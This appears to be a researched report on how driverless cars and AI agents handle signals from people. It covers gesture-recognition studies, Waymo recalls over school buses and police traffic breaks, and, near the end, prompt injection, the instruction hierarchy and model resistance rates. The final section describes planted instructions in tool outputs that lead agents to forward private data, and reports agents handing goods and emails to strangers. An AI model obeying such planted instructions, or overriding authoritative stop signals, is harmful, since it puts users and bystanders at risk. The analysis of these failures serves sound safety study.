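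"Stop" was the system's weakest class. It recognised 91% of the "stop" samples and labelled nearly all the rest "no gesture". Li and colleagues had trained it to avoid mistaking "stop" for an order to move. The difference between the two errors may not matter much on the road, because a taxi that sees no gesture may keep driving, as it would after a "go". About one in five of the system's "stop" reports was a false alarm.

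The system did worse in darkness, with an F1 score of 0.81 on a small sample of artificially darkened video. When it abstained on the 10% of cases where it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell to 3.2%.

*GestureFuse* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores for a more recent system by some of the same researchers, with 88.8% accuracy and an average F1 score of 0.82 on a different set of recordings. The two results aren't directly comparable, and the later test used only five recordings. The later system classifies each moment using video from before and after it. This helps because different commands can briefly put the arms in the same position, but a car at a junction can't wait to see what the officer does next.

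Some available training data poorly represents real junctions. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, criticises an older Chinese collection of 21 videos in which people imitate police gestures indoors or on pavements. The collection's labels start some time after each gesture begins, so software trained on them may respond late.

None of these systems would be much use for interpreting a British van driver's informal wave, since they can only classify a gesture as one of the commands they were trained on.

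### Everyday gestures and general-purpose models

Vision-language models, which take images or video and text as input and produce text, might fill that gap. They learn from huge collections of pictures and writing, so they may have learned the meaning of gestures that no traffic dataset includes.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested three vision-language models without extra training. They filmed one actor making gestures such as "stop", "reverse", "follow" and "hail" in eight clips of one to four seconds. The actor stood against a white wall, one or two metres from the camera.

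In the main test, each model received eight frames at a time, about a quarter of a second of video, and assigned them one of nine labels. For comparison, the researchers assigned the same labels to captions written by licensed drivers.

| Model or comparison | Accuracy | F1 score | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 0.72 | 0.70 | Reliable on "left", "reverse" and "stop" |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.52 | 0.39 | Good on "hail" and "stop", but confused "reverse" with "stop" |
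| Qwen2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | Answered "stop" 56 times out of 62 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | Answered "hail" 53 times out of 62 |

Qwen2 and VideoLLaMA2 each gave nearly the same answer every time, so they were hardly recognising the gestures. Mistaking "reverse" for "stop" is easier to understand, because both gestures involve palms facing the driver. One of the human captions for the "reverse" clip also described a signal to stop or slow down.

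The human score is an awkward benchmark because the people writing captions had seen the whole video and knew its title, which gave them an advantage over the models. Their captions still scored only 0.70, probably because a quarter of a second is often too short to show a complete gesture.

Bossen and colleagues tried two other measures. They compared the meaning of each model's captions with a reference description, and the models' average similarity scores of 0.44 to 0.50 were not far below the human captions' 0.54. The researchers then had a volunteer act out captions of the "reverse" clip and measured how closely the movements matched the original. The reference description produced the best match and Qwen2's caption the worst. The second test used only one clip, and the volunteer and the actor were different heights.

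The researchers concluded that none of the three models was reliable enough for driving. That was reasonable for those models, but the study is too narrow to show what vision-language models in general could do, even in 2025. The researchers chose models small enough to run on one graphics card without an internet connection, which excluded GPT-4o, then one of the leading commercial models. A carmaker might make a similar choice, because a car can't rely on a mobile signal to interpret gestures.

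### Do newer tests give a different answer?

GPT-4o also struggled with real street video. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (Tran, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model could tell from frames of short dashcam clips if a pedestrian was gesturing to the car. It missed the gesture or gave an uncertain answer in 21 of the 23 clips that contained one. Most of these gestures were small and quick, such as a hand raised at waist height. One was a nod that the researcher could not find even after watching the clip repeatedly.

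The model also wrongly reported a gesture, or gave an uncertain answer, in 26 of 46 clips without one. In some of these clips the pedestrian was adjusting a hat or holding a phone, but more often they had only looked at the car or crossed in front of it. Tran and colleagues designed their study to find the causes of errors rather than to measure performance, so these rates are only a rough guide.

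*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the 2025 study. It tested five models on 600 photographs of six clear hand gestures, including an open palm, a pointing finger and a thumbs-up, and paired each photograph with eight settings. The models had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses: stop at once, take care, get help, do nothing, or check with a person. The right response to an open palm was to stop at once on a busy road, but to do nothing in a living room.

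GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. Telling it what the gesture was raised its response accuracy to only 56.2%, so most of its mistakes came after it had recognised the gesture. A program that ignored the photograph and gave the most common answer for each setting would have scored 58.3%.

The answer key is open to dispute, though. It treats a thumbs-up on a busy road as a reason to take care and, in seven of the eight settings, a finger held to the lips as a reason to check with a person. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often other people would choose the same answers, so it is unclear what a good score would be.

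The results on uncertainty are more worrying. Checking with a person was the right response in a quarter of cases. Three of the models never chose it and a fourth chose it 16 times in 4,800, so a taxi built on any of these four would almost never have asked for help with a puzzling gesture. GPT-4o chose it about as often as it should have, but frequently in the wrong cases.

The finding that small vision-language models misread gestures has therefore held up, at least for the small models in the 2026 test, which correctly identified only 46% to 85% of gestures even in clear photographs. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) repeats the warning that such models are not yet reliable enough for safety, but it relies on the 2025 work, so it adds no independent evidence. The low scores from 2025 are a poor guide to today's best models, because the most advanced model in any of these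 tests was GPT-4o, from 2024, and none of them tested a leading model from late 2026 on moving gestures in a real street.

### Whom is the gesture for?

An officer often holds back one line of traffic while waving another through. Bossen and colleagues filmed two signals of this kind, each combining a "stop" for the camera's car with a "go" for someone else. They scored only the part meant for the camera's car, so their results don't show whether a model could separate the "stop" from the "go".

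The direction an officer faces is an obvious clue. The recordings behind GestureFuse include labels for this direction, but Li and colleagues left those labels out of the recognition task. Even a good estimate of direction may not identify the right lane. If the taxi is 30 metres from the officer and the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a gesture aimed at the taxi and one aimed at the next lane differ in direction by less than seven degrees. The software would also need to take into account which line of traffic has just been moving and whether the driver alongside is responding.

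In the street clips, GPT-4o relied on where pedestrians were looking, how close they were and whether their path crossed the car's. These clues are sensible, but they led it to label people as gesturing when they were only crossing the road. Its explanations often mentioned that other pedestrians nearby made it harder to tell whom a movement was for.

Some research makes recognition easier by removing this problem. *Gesture Matters* (2026) draws on a collection of more than 1,000 pedestrian videos, but it isolates one pedestrian in each frame and removes the background. It also leaves out gestures it classes as ambiguous, such as "don't understand". This is a fair way to test whether software can classify an arm movement, but a taxi will often have several pedestrians in view.

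### Gestures that offend in some countries

AI systems may not know which meaning of a gesture applies in a particular country. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with gestures that are offensive in some places. Its dataset contains 288 combinations of 25 gestures and 85 countries. About five people from the country's region rated each combination. A gesture counted as offensive in a country if at least three of them found it offensive or rude, or if one called it hateful.

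The researchers asked image generators to draw the gestures and recorded how often the generators refused. They asked the other models whether each gesture was offensive in a particular country.

| System | Offensive gestures refused or flagged | Harmless gestures correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, an image generator | 11% | 93–99% |
| Imagen 3, an image generator | 48% | 70% |
| Language models | 63–99% | 1–61% |
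| Three vision-language models, including GPT-4o | 70–87% | 30–42% |

The language models and these vision-language models caught many offensive gestures largely because they flagged too many gestures overall. The worst language model flagged 99% of the offensive gestures and 99% of the harmless ones. Describing a scene made the vision-language models flag even more harmless gestures, and the share they accepted fell to between 15% and 33%.

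The models also favoured American meanings. When a gesture was friendly in the United States but offensive in another country, GPT-4o wrongly approved it for that country 83% of the time. Phi-3 Vision did so only 13% of the time, but the right answer was apparently always "no", so a model that tended to refuse would have scored well without knowing anything about the country. In a separate comparison, a vision-language model from Meta classified 65% of gestures correctly in American settings and 48% elsewhere.

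This lean was not consistent. When a gesture was harmless in the United States but offensive elsewhere, GPT-4o was right about the other country 87% of the time but about the United States only 30% of the time. Yerukola and colleagues suggest that the model's tendency to flag too many gestures as offensive may explain this.

It matters little if a taxi fails to notice an insult, but the study's 25 gestures include an open palm, a pointing finger and a beckoning hand, which people also use to give directions. A model that assumes American meanings might misread a driver in Athens or Osaka. This is a reason to test a taxi's software in each country, but it doesn't show that the software would fail there, because the study tested only whether gestures were offensive and its models are no longer the newest.

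### An officer or a person in a yellow vest?

In February 2019, Waymo published a video showing one of its cars responding to a police officer at a junction where the traffic lights had failed. Salon's *Waymo driverless cars now understand hand signals from police officers* (2019) reports that the car stopped and waited for the officer's signal before going on. The officer wore a yellow high-visibility jacket, and Waymo played the video at three times normal speed.

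The video didn't show how much the officer's gesture affected the taxi's behaviour. A commenter on a blog post, brad (2019), *Waymo shows off how it obeys a cop redirecting traffic*, pointed out that the cross traffic had cleared and a car in the next lane was already moving through the junction. The taxi might have moved too without understanding the hand signal. The post also mentions an unconfirmed report that the car had waited for approval from Waymo's remote operations centre.

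Waymo (2024) has since announced that an outside testing company, TÜV SÜD, had confirmed on a closed course that Waymo's cars could recognise officers' instructions. The announcement includes no success rate and nothing about impostors.

Another commenter on the 2019 post asked how the car could know that the person in the junction was really an officer. Several clues could help, though an impostor can copy most of them.

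| Clue | Why it helps | Can an impostor copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform or vest | Officers and flaggers usually wear one | A vest easily, a convincing uniform with more effort |
| Position | People directing traffic stand where drivers can see them | Yes, by standing there |
| Failed light, crash or road works | There is a reason for someone to direct traffic | Hard to create safely, but an impostor can go where one already exists |
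| Other drivers' behaviour | They may have noticed something the taxi missed | Yes, once the first few drivers have obeyed |
| Check with the operator | Staff can consult police or road-works records | Not easily, unless staff rely only on the car's own cameras |

A vest on its own is weak evidence that someone is authorised to direct traffic, because builders, cyclists and delivery workers wear them too, but the person's position and behaviour can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of every 1,000 people in yellow vests near a road are authorised, which is 5%. If 40 of those 50 are standing in the road and signalling to several lines of cars, and 10 of the other 950 are doing the same, then 80% of the people signalling this way are authorised.

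This works well against innocent mistakes, such as confusing a builder with a flagger. It is much less useful against an impostor, who will stand and gesture like an officer. It also can't separate an officer from a passer-by directing cars around a crash, because she isn't pretending to be anyone.

The blog's author thought impostors were a minor concern. He asked whether anyone had heard of a person directing traffic to cause trouble, and argued that human drivers would be fooled too. If an impostor fooled only the driverless car, he reasoned, the drivers behind would honk, which would probably prompt its operations centre to step in. That helps on a busy road, but at night there may be nobody behind the taxi to honk. People might also be more willing to trick an empty car than one with a driver who could confront them.

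Checking with the operator is the best protection in the table, but it can be slow when many cars need it at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. The cars treat such junctions as four-way stops, but sometimes send the company a request to confirm this. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. Police were also directing traffic by hand at junctions during the power cut.

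Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The same information could help a car judge whether someone directing traffic is genuine. That is more likely if the power company reports that the lights there are out, and an impostor would find that report harder to fake than a vest. But the report confirms only that the junction needs an officer, and the person directing traffic may be a member of the public who stepped in before one arrived.

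## What have driverless vehicles done when people signalled to them?

Driverless cars have moved off while a police officer or a school bus was still signalling them to wait, and one tried to get past a police roadblock. People have also trapped passengers by standing in front of the car. Nearly all the recent evidence concerns Waymo, whose robotaxis operate in 15 American cities. Police, schools and regulators recorded most of this evidence, so it covers failures much better than successes, and formal signals much better than informal ones such as waves and flashed headlights.

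### An officer who disappears from view

In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall over how its cars responded to people directing traffic by hand. In a recall, a manufacturer formally notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, of a safety defect. The remedy was a software update, which Claims Journal reports Waymo completed on 6 November, two weeks before announcing the recall.

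In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall appears to cover all 4,488 cars in the fleet, which use two generations of Waymo's driving system. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer before something blocked its view of the officer. These accounts suggest that the officer had told the car to wait, and that the car moved once it could no longer see the officer.

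A human driver whom an officer has told to stop would normally keep waiting if a bus passed between them, because the bus hasn't cancelled the order. Software that responds only to gestures it can currently see no longer has an order to follow once the bus blocks its view. It could store the last command, but a stored "go" is more dangerous than a stored "stop", since the officer may have changed the signal while hidden. A stored "stop" can also go out of date if the officer has left in a patrol car.

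Waymo's cars could have fairly passed TÜV SÜD's closed-course test on officers' instructions and still had this fault. A car might recognise a raised palm in plain view but fail to determine what it requires ten seconds later, when a bus blocks the view.

### Driving round the police

California police sometimes hold back freeway traffic without closing the road, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. One or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, opening a gap ahead where crews can clear debris or deal with a crash. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers being confused by a first traffic break, but slowing down and staying behind the patrol car anyway.

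On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car came up to a police traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco and tried to get past it. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which the car edges towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitates. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Several officers moved their cars to block the Waymo, and one swerved into the gap it was heading for. The Waymo then went back to its place in the queue.

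Freeway queues often form behind breakdowns, which drivers can sensibly steer around. The car's software may have treated the patrol cars as a similar obstacle and failed to recognize that the officers were giving an order. A human driver who had never heard of a traffic break could still work out from the flashing lights and strange driving what the officers wanted. The Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo, so the car had no warning of the traffic break from the company.

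San Francisco's deputy police chief, Nicole Jones, told PERF that motorcycle officers stopped a Waymo at a junction to let a motorcade through, but the car then drove around an officer and into the motorcade's lane. In Austin, cars run by Cruise, which has since stopped operating there, kept approaching motorcycle officers who were directing traffic, until the officers feared for their safety. Austin lieutenant William White says Waymo's cars also respond inconsistently to traffic control.

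Five days after the traffic break, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The DMV mentioned both that incident and the traffic break, whose video had attracted millions of views, but Paoletto reports that it based its finding of an "imminent hazard" on repeated entries into construction zones. The ban is therefore better evidence of how the cars respond to cones and closed lanes than of how they respond to people.

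On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a passage quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo gave two possible explanations for the problem with construction zones. Either the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or it had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If the second explanation is right, better recognition of cones would not have been enough, because the software could have seen them and still driven through.

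Seven cars in one day and three at one closure also show how a fleet differs from human drivers. If one confused motorist drives between the cones, the next may notice the mistake, but cars that run the same software are likely to repeat it there. A fault that is rare across the whole network can therefore be frequent at one badly marked closure.

Waymo's summer measures did not solve the problem. According to Rivers, the company reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, and told Associated Press and other outlets that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo also stopped using freeways outside California, although the state's order did not apply there. KQED's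 *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* says California's restriction will last until Waymo has corrected the problems.

A car that stays off freeways encounters fewer closures and traffic breaks, but Hogan asks what happens if police divert traffic onto a highway where the car isn't allowed to go. The car would then have to disobey either the officer or the conditions under which it's allowed to drive.

### Stopping for a school bus, then leaving

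When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign from its side, other drivers must stop and stay stopped until the signals are turned off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped, or began to, and then drove on while the signals were still active.

The company explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were designed to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The two features then combined as follows:

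1. The car stopped or slowed for a school bus with its signals on.
2. The software predicted the bus's next move and concluded that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. It decided that the car should move to clear the way.
4. The car passed the bus while its lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

The car had therefore responded to the formal signal, then overridden it because of a guess about what the bus driver wanted. A stop arm settles who should move, so that drivers don't have to work it out for themselves while children are crossing. In Raz's terms, it gives drivers a pre-emptive reason to stop, which should have replaced the usual courtesy of making room for a bus, but the software weighed the two against each other.

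The update stopped the vehicles from prioritising making way over staying still for an active school bus. The dates matter for judging whether it worked.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the faulty release widely |
| 22 September 2025 | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then continues |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix |
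| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says media reports prompted the first investigation. The reports were about an incident in Atlanta. According to a NHTSA letter, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and passed in front of it. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

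The Austin school district itself counted 19 incidents. In one, a Waymo car moved off just after a student walked in front of it, while the student was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five of the incidents happened after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to.

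The later inquiry, a recall query, covers 2,895 cars. NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix (Peverieri and Sriram, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the federal filing. The post also reports Waymo's statement that it has made "significant improvements" and received no citations since March.

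The statement that "most" incidents came after the fix may sound worse than it is, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA opened its query nearly a year after the fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 40 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 60 in the 35 school weeks after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 5 to about 1.7. The real rate could have fallen by more, or not at all. The regulator's statement does show that the cars kept passing school buses after Waymo had updated its whole fleet.

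Waymo's figure is hard to interpret too. A car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and decides to issue one, and the months since March include the summer holidays. The fix may also have worked as designed while the cars failed for other reasons. At least one later incident had a different cause.

### Asking a person for help

That incident happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs it from video. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus with its red lights on and two stop arms out. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

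The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise it from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle went by. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its arms were still out. The vehicle behind the car followed, and there was no crash.

The software had behaved well up to that point, since it had stopped and asked for help when it was unsure. Someone working for its principal made the mistake. The company could have a second person check before a car leaves a possible school bus, or keep the car stopped while its cameras still show a stop arm. Either rule would cause some unnecessary waiting, but that seems acceptable when a child may be crossing.

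Other drivers' behaviour would have been a poor guide here. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, so a driverless car that copied them would have driven past even sooner. This also makes the incident weak evidence that driverless cars are worse than people at stopping for school buses, although a company that promises safer driving can't use other drivers' carelessness as an excuse.

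Remote help failed in another way during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, when requests from cars at dark junctions arrived faster than staff could answer them. A substation fire had cut power to about 130,000 customers, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

At a junction where the traffic lights are out, drivers have much more to guide them than the official rule. Hogan describes drivers nodding or waving to settle whose turn it is, and they also edge forward or hang back. A driverless car that has stopped to wait for a message from headquarters takes no part in this. Other drivers may give it a turn, see that it doesn't move, and then have to decide whether it is safe to go first.

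Waymo's remedy of giving its cars more information about power cuts makes sense because a power cut can affect hundreds of junctions in the same way, so one reliable report can replace hundreds of separate questions. It would not help when a single school bus is hard to interpret.

### When people take advantage of a cautious car

A driverless car has to stop for someone who stands in front of it, whatever that person wants. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. She filmed them while the car stayed where it was.

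The car had not misunderstood anything, and it would have been wrong to drive at the men. A car that nudged people aside would sooner or later injure someone who had only dropped their keys. A human driver might have reversed, sounded the horn or shouted. The company can give passengers some of the same protection without making the car less likely to stop. It can connect them to its staff at once, keep the doors locked and record who is outside, and it could also let the car back away when there is room.

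Activists have exploited this caution with traffic cones. In 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group opposed to the spread of robotaxis, found that placing a cone on a robotaxi's bonnet would immobilise it. Its members did this to cars run by Cruise and Waymo. A human driver would get out and remove the cone. Staying still may be the safest response for an empty car, since the cone blocks part of its view, but that lets a single passer-by take the car out of service until somebody comes to remove the cone.

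A well-known video from Los Angeles seems to show a robot accepting permission from someone who had no authority to give it. In September 2022, a delivery robot reached the police tape around a suspected shooting near Hollywood High School. A bystander lifted the tape, and the robot went under it and through the scene.

However, Serve Robotics, the company that ran the robot, said that a human operator was in control and decided to cross. The operator saw someone make way and apparently took the gesture as permission, as a pedestrian might have done. The case is therefore evidence about a person working through a robot's cameras, and it doesn't show that the robot's software would have made the same mistake.

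Confirmed cases of robotaxis obeying an impostor's hand signals are hard to find. Perhaps few people have tried it, or those who succeeded didn't report it. In the incidents above, people controlled the vehicle by blocking it, covering it or clearing its path, none of which requires imitating an officer. A company that guarded only against people posing as officers would miss these more common methods.

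### What video studies add

Videos of ordinary traffic can show small misunderstandings that are never reported to regulators. In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) examined videos that members of the public posted of rides in Waymo cars and in Teslas using "Full Self-Driving" software. They focused on yielding, in which road users work out who goes first.

They found that the cars sometimes did not yield when they should have, and sometimes did not go when another road user yielded to them. The second failure resembles the taxi ignoring the van driver's offer. If a car stays still after another driver has slowed for it, that driver may reasonably read its hesitation as an offer in return, and both may then start at once.

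The videos can't show how often this happened, because people choose which rides to post and may prefer the awkward ones. The cars in them were also running software that is now several years old. By 2025, Austin's police chief, Lisa Davis, was telling PERF that the cars will go through a yellow light if nobody is there, though people might expect them to be very cautious. Police call this "opportunistic" driving. This is one chief's impression of one city, but it is a reason to doubt that hesitation is still the cars' main fault.

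In a later video study, *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) recorded robots moving among people going about their day. They found that the robots got through largely because people accommodated them, often with small adjustments that an observer could easily miss. This makes successes harder to count, because an encounter may end smoothly when a pedestrian steps aside or a driver waits a little longer, even if the machine has understood nothing.

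It also suggests that the cars' performance depends partly on human patience. A few robotaxis in a city can rely on people nearby to work around them. People may be less willing to do this if they meet a hesitant car at every junction. Two hesitant cars may also meet with no human there to sort it out. The videos do not show when either would become a serious problem.

### How bad is the record?

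Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how often its cars misread a signal, because the number of signals they have encountered isn't available with the incidents. If the cars in Austin had encountered 1,000 stopped school buses by the time of the 19th incident, they would have failed about once in every 53 encounters. If they had encountered 50,000, they would have failed about once in every 2,600. The first rate would be alarming, while the second might compare well with human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include the figures.

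Failures are also much easier to find than successes. Cameras on Austin's school buses record vehicles that pass the stop arms, manufacturers must report safety defects, and people share videos of police chasing a robotaxi back into line. A car that waits properly behind a school bus appears in none of these records. Neither does a car that hesitates or misses someone's wave, so some kinds of failure are probably undercounted too.

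Waymo's defenders can point to a strong crash record. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that the company's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers (cited in Tsipursky, 2026, *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*). Waymo's own comparison puts serious crashes 95% lower, according to Rivers. When the company announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also cited a large reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians (Campus Safety, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*).

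If the cars often crashed because they misread signals, those crashes would appear in these totals, so the harm so far is probably small compared with what human drivers cause. But the totals don't measure how well the cars read signals. Waymo reported no collisions from the 2025 school-bus fault or the closed freeway lanes, so a crash count would leave out those incidents. Tsipursky points out that such statistics also miss cars that block emergency crews. NHTSA warned in July 2026 that it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

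A lack of crashes is less reassuring when other people prevented them. On Interstate 280, the officers kept the Waymo out of the cleared stretch of road. At a school bus, a child or parent may see the car coming and wait. Both count as safe trips for the driverless car in crash statistics.

Police officials in four cities told PERF that they had not found driverless cars more dangerous to the public than human drivers. Jones, who complained about the motorcade, thought that overall the cars were doing "a pretty good job". Police see both kinds of driver, which makes their views useful, but these are impressions from before the problems of late 2026.

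Waymo is better placed to measure this, because its cars record what happens around them. But White said the company hadn't shown Austin police any video. According to White, Waymo had in some cases reviewed an incident and replied that the car had operated within its parameters, until White found body-camera footage of the car breaking the law. This is only White's side of the dispute, and Waymo may have been judging the car against its design while the lieutenant judged it against the traffic code. Even so, a city can't settle such disagreements if the company alone holds most of the recordings.

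The public record has the least evidence about drivers who flash their headlights to let a driverless car go first. A robotaxi that ignores the flash usually just waits, and the other driver goes first. If it accepts the offer and turns safely, nobody has any reason to notice. Waymo's recalls therefore give little indication of whether its cars treat a flash as an offer, a warning or nothing.

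## What do software agents do with instructions from people they do not work for?

Software agents often obey instructions from people they do not work for. Developers train language models to rank instructions by source, and in one large test the best model never followed an instruction planted in the material it was reading. Other models in the test followed most of the planted instructions, and agents in live trials have handed goods, files and private emails to people who simply asked for them. Researchers have paid much less attention to cases where an agent ignores an outsider who is right.

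### Why a model can confuse its user with a stranger

The taxi can easily tell its passenger from the van's driver, because the passenger speaks from inside the car and the driver flashes from outside it. An email assistant has a harder job, because its language model reads the user's request, the business's instructions and the text of a supplier's email as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model works out its response from the whole sequence.

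The software around the model labels messages to show where they come from. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, every message has a role. "System" messages come from OpenAI, "developer" messages from the business that built the product, and "user" messages from the person using it. "Tool" messages contain whatever a program returns, such as a web page or an email. The application sets the role, so a supplier can't turn an email into a user message by claiming to be the user. But the model still has to learn to rely on the label rather than the message's wording.

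A label covers a whole message, so text that a user pastes in gets the user's label even if someone else wrote it. The Model Spec describes a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary. The article ends with an instruction to the assistant to forward private data. The assistant should write the summary and ask whether the user actually wants the data forwarded.

Labels also identify the channel a message came through, not the person who sent it. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises current methods for assigning trust through a few fixed roles. A note from the user's manager, a supplier's invoice and a fraudster's message may all reach the assistant as tool outputs. The taxi would be in the same position if it knew that a signal came from outside the car but not whether an officer had given it.

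### A low rank is different from no authority

Researchers at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. The programmer Simon Willison reported at the time, in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, that the researchers noted a model that refused every instruction in untrusted text might serve people badly, because some of those instructions are harmless. The researchers instead trained models to consider whether a lower-ranking instruction supports the goals of higher-ranking ones or conflicts with them.

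Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a precise version of the ranking, which runs system, developer, user, tool. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses. Taking the roles in order, let *Cᵢ* be the set of responses that would satisfy role *i*. Then:

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if that leaves at least one response; otherwise *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁

The model follows an instruction only if it can do so without violating the instructions it has already accepted from higher-priority sources. Suppose the developer tells the model never to reveal a PIN, the user asks for a French summary of an email, and the email demands the PIN. A French summary that omits the PIN satisfies both the developer and the user. The model ignores the email's demand because meeting it would violate the developer's instruction.

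Suppose a user asks an assistant only to summarise a supplier's email, and the email ends "please forward this to your whole team". The assistant could satisfy both the user and the supplier by summarising the email and forwarding it, so the rule, read literally, requires the assistant to forward it. The rule ranks instructions, which helps only when they conflict, and these do not. It therefore gives users little protection against strangers who ask for something the users never thought to forbid.

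OpenAI's Model Spec closes this gap by giving tool outputs, attachments, images and quoted text a level called "No Authority". The assistant must treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has delegated some of that authority to them. Under this rule, the supplier's line is evidence of what the supplier wants, and the assistant has no duty to act on it.

Users can delegate authority without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a clarification about this kind of delegation in October 2025, and their summary of the August 2026 update mentions no change to the rule. The October text sorts instructions in tool outputs as follows.

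| Instruction in a tool output | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Clearly unrelated to the task | Ignore it |
| Clearly intended, and low risk | Follow it |
| Possibly intended, but could have serious side effects | Ask |
| Anything else | Make a best guess and tell the user prominently what it assumed |

The assistant should also consider how well the user knows the source and how much control they have over it. An instruction file in the project's folder deserves more trust than a stray file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

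The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and is usually up to three months ahead of how they actually behave. In OpenAI's own tests, its later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80s per cent. But OpenAI ran those tests on text conversations and has not yet extended them to agents, so they are weak evidence of how an assistant that can send email would behave.

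### How well do trained models resist?

Guo and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-5 Mini, on simple conflicts in which a lower-ranking message was designed to make it break a higher-ranking instruction. A second model wrote these messages, tested them on GPT-5 Mini and revised them as it improved. A short program then checked whether GPT-5 Mini had followed the higher-ranking instruction, which avoided relying on an AI judge that it might learn to fool.

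Across 16 tests, the model followed the higher-priority instruction in 94.1% of cases, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, but these attackers still succeeded about one time in eight.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations from many companies. In 1,824 of its scenarios, the user makes an ordinary request and a tool returns material containing an instruction the user never gave. The models resisted 69.6% of these instructions on average. They did better, at 84.6%, when the user challenged the system's rules.

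The averages conceal enormous differences between models. The table also shows how much it helped to warn the model in detail about planted instructions.

| Model | Resisted overall | With no warning | With a detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT 5.4 | 97% | 94% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93% | 84% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66% | 56% | 75% |
| Grok 4.20 | 61% | 31% | 89% |
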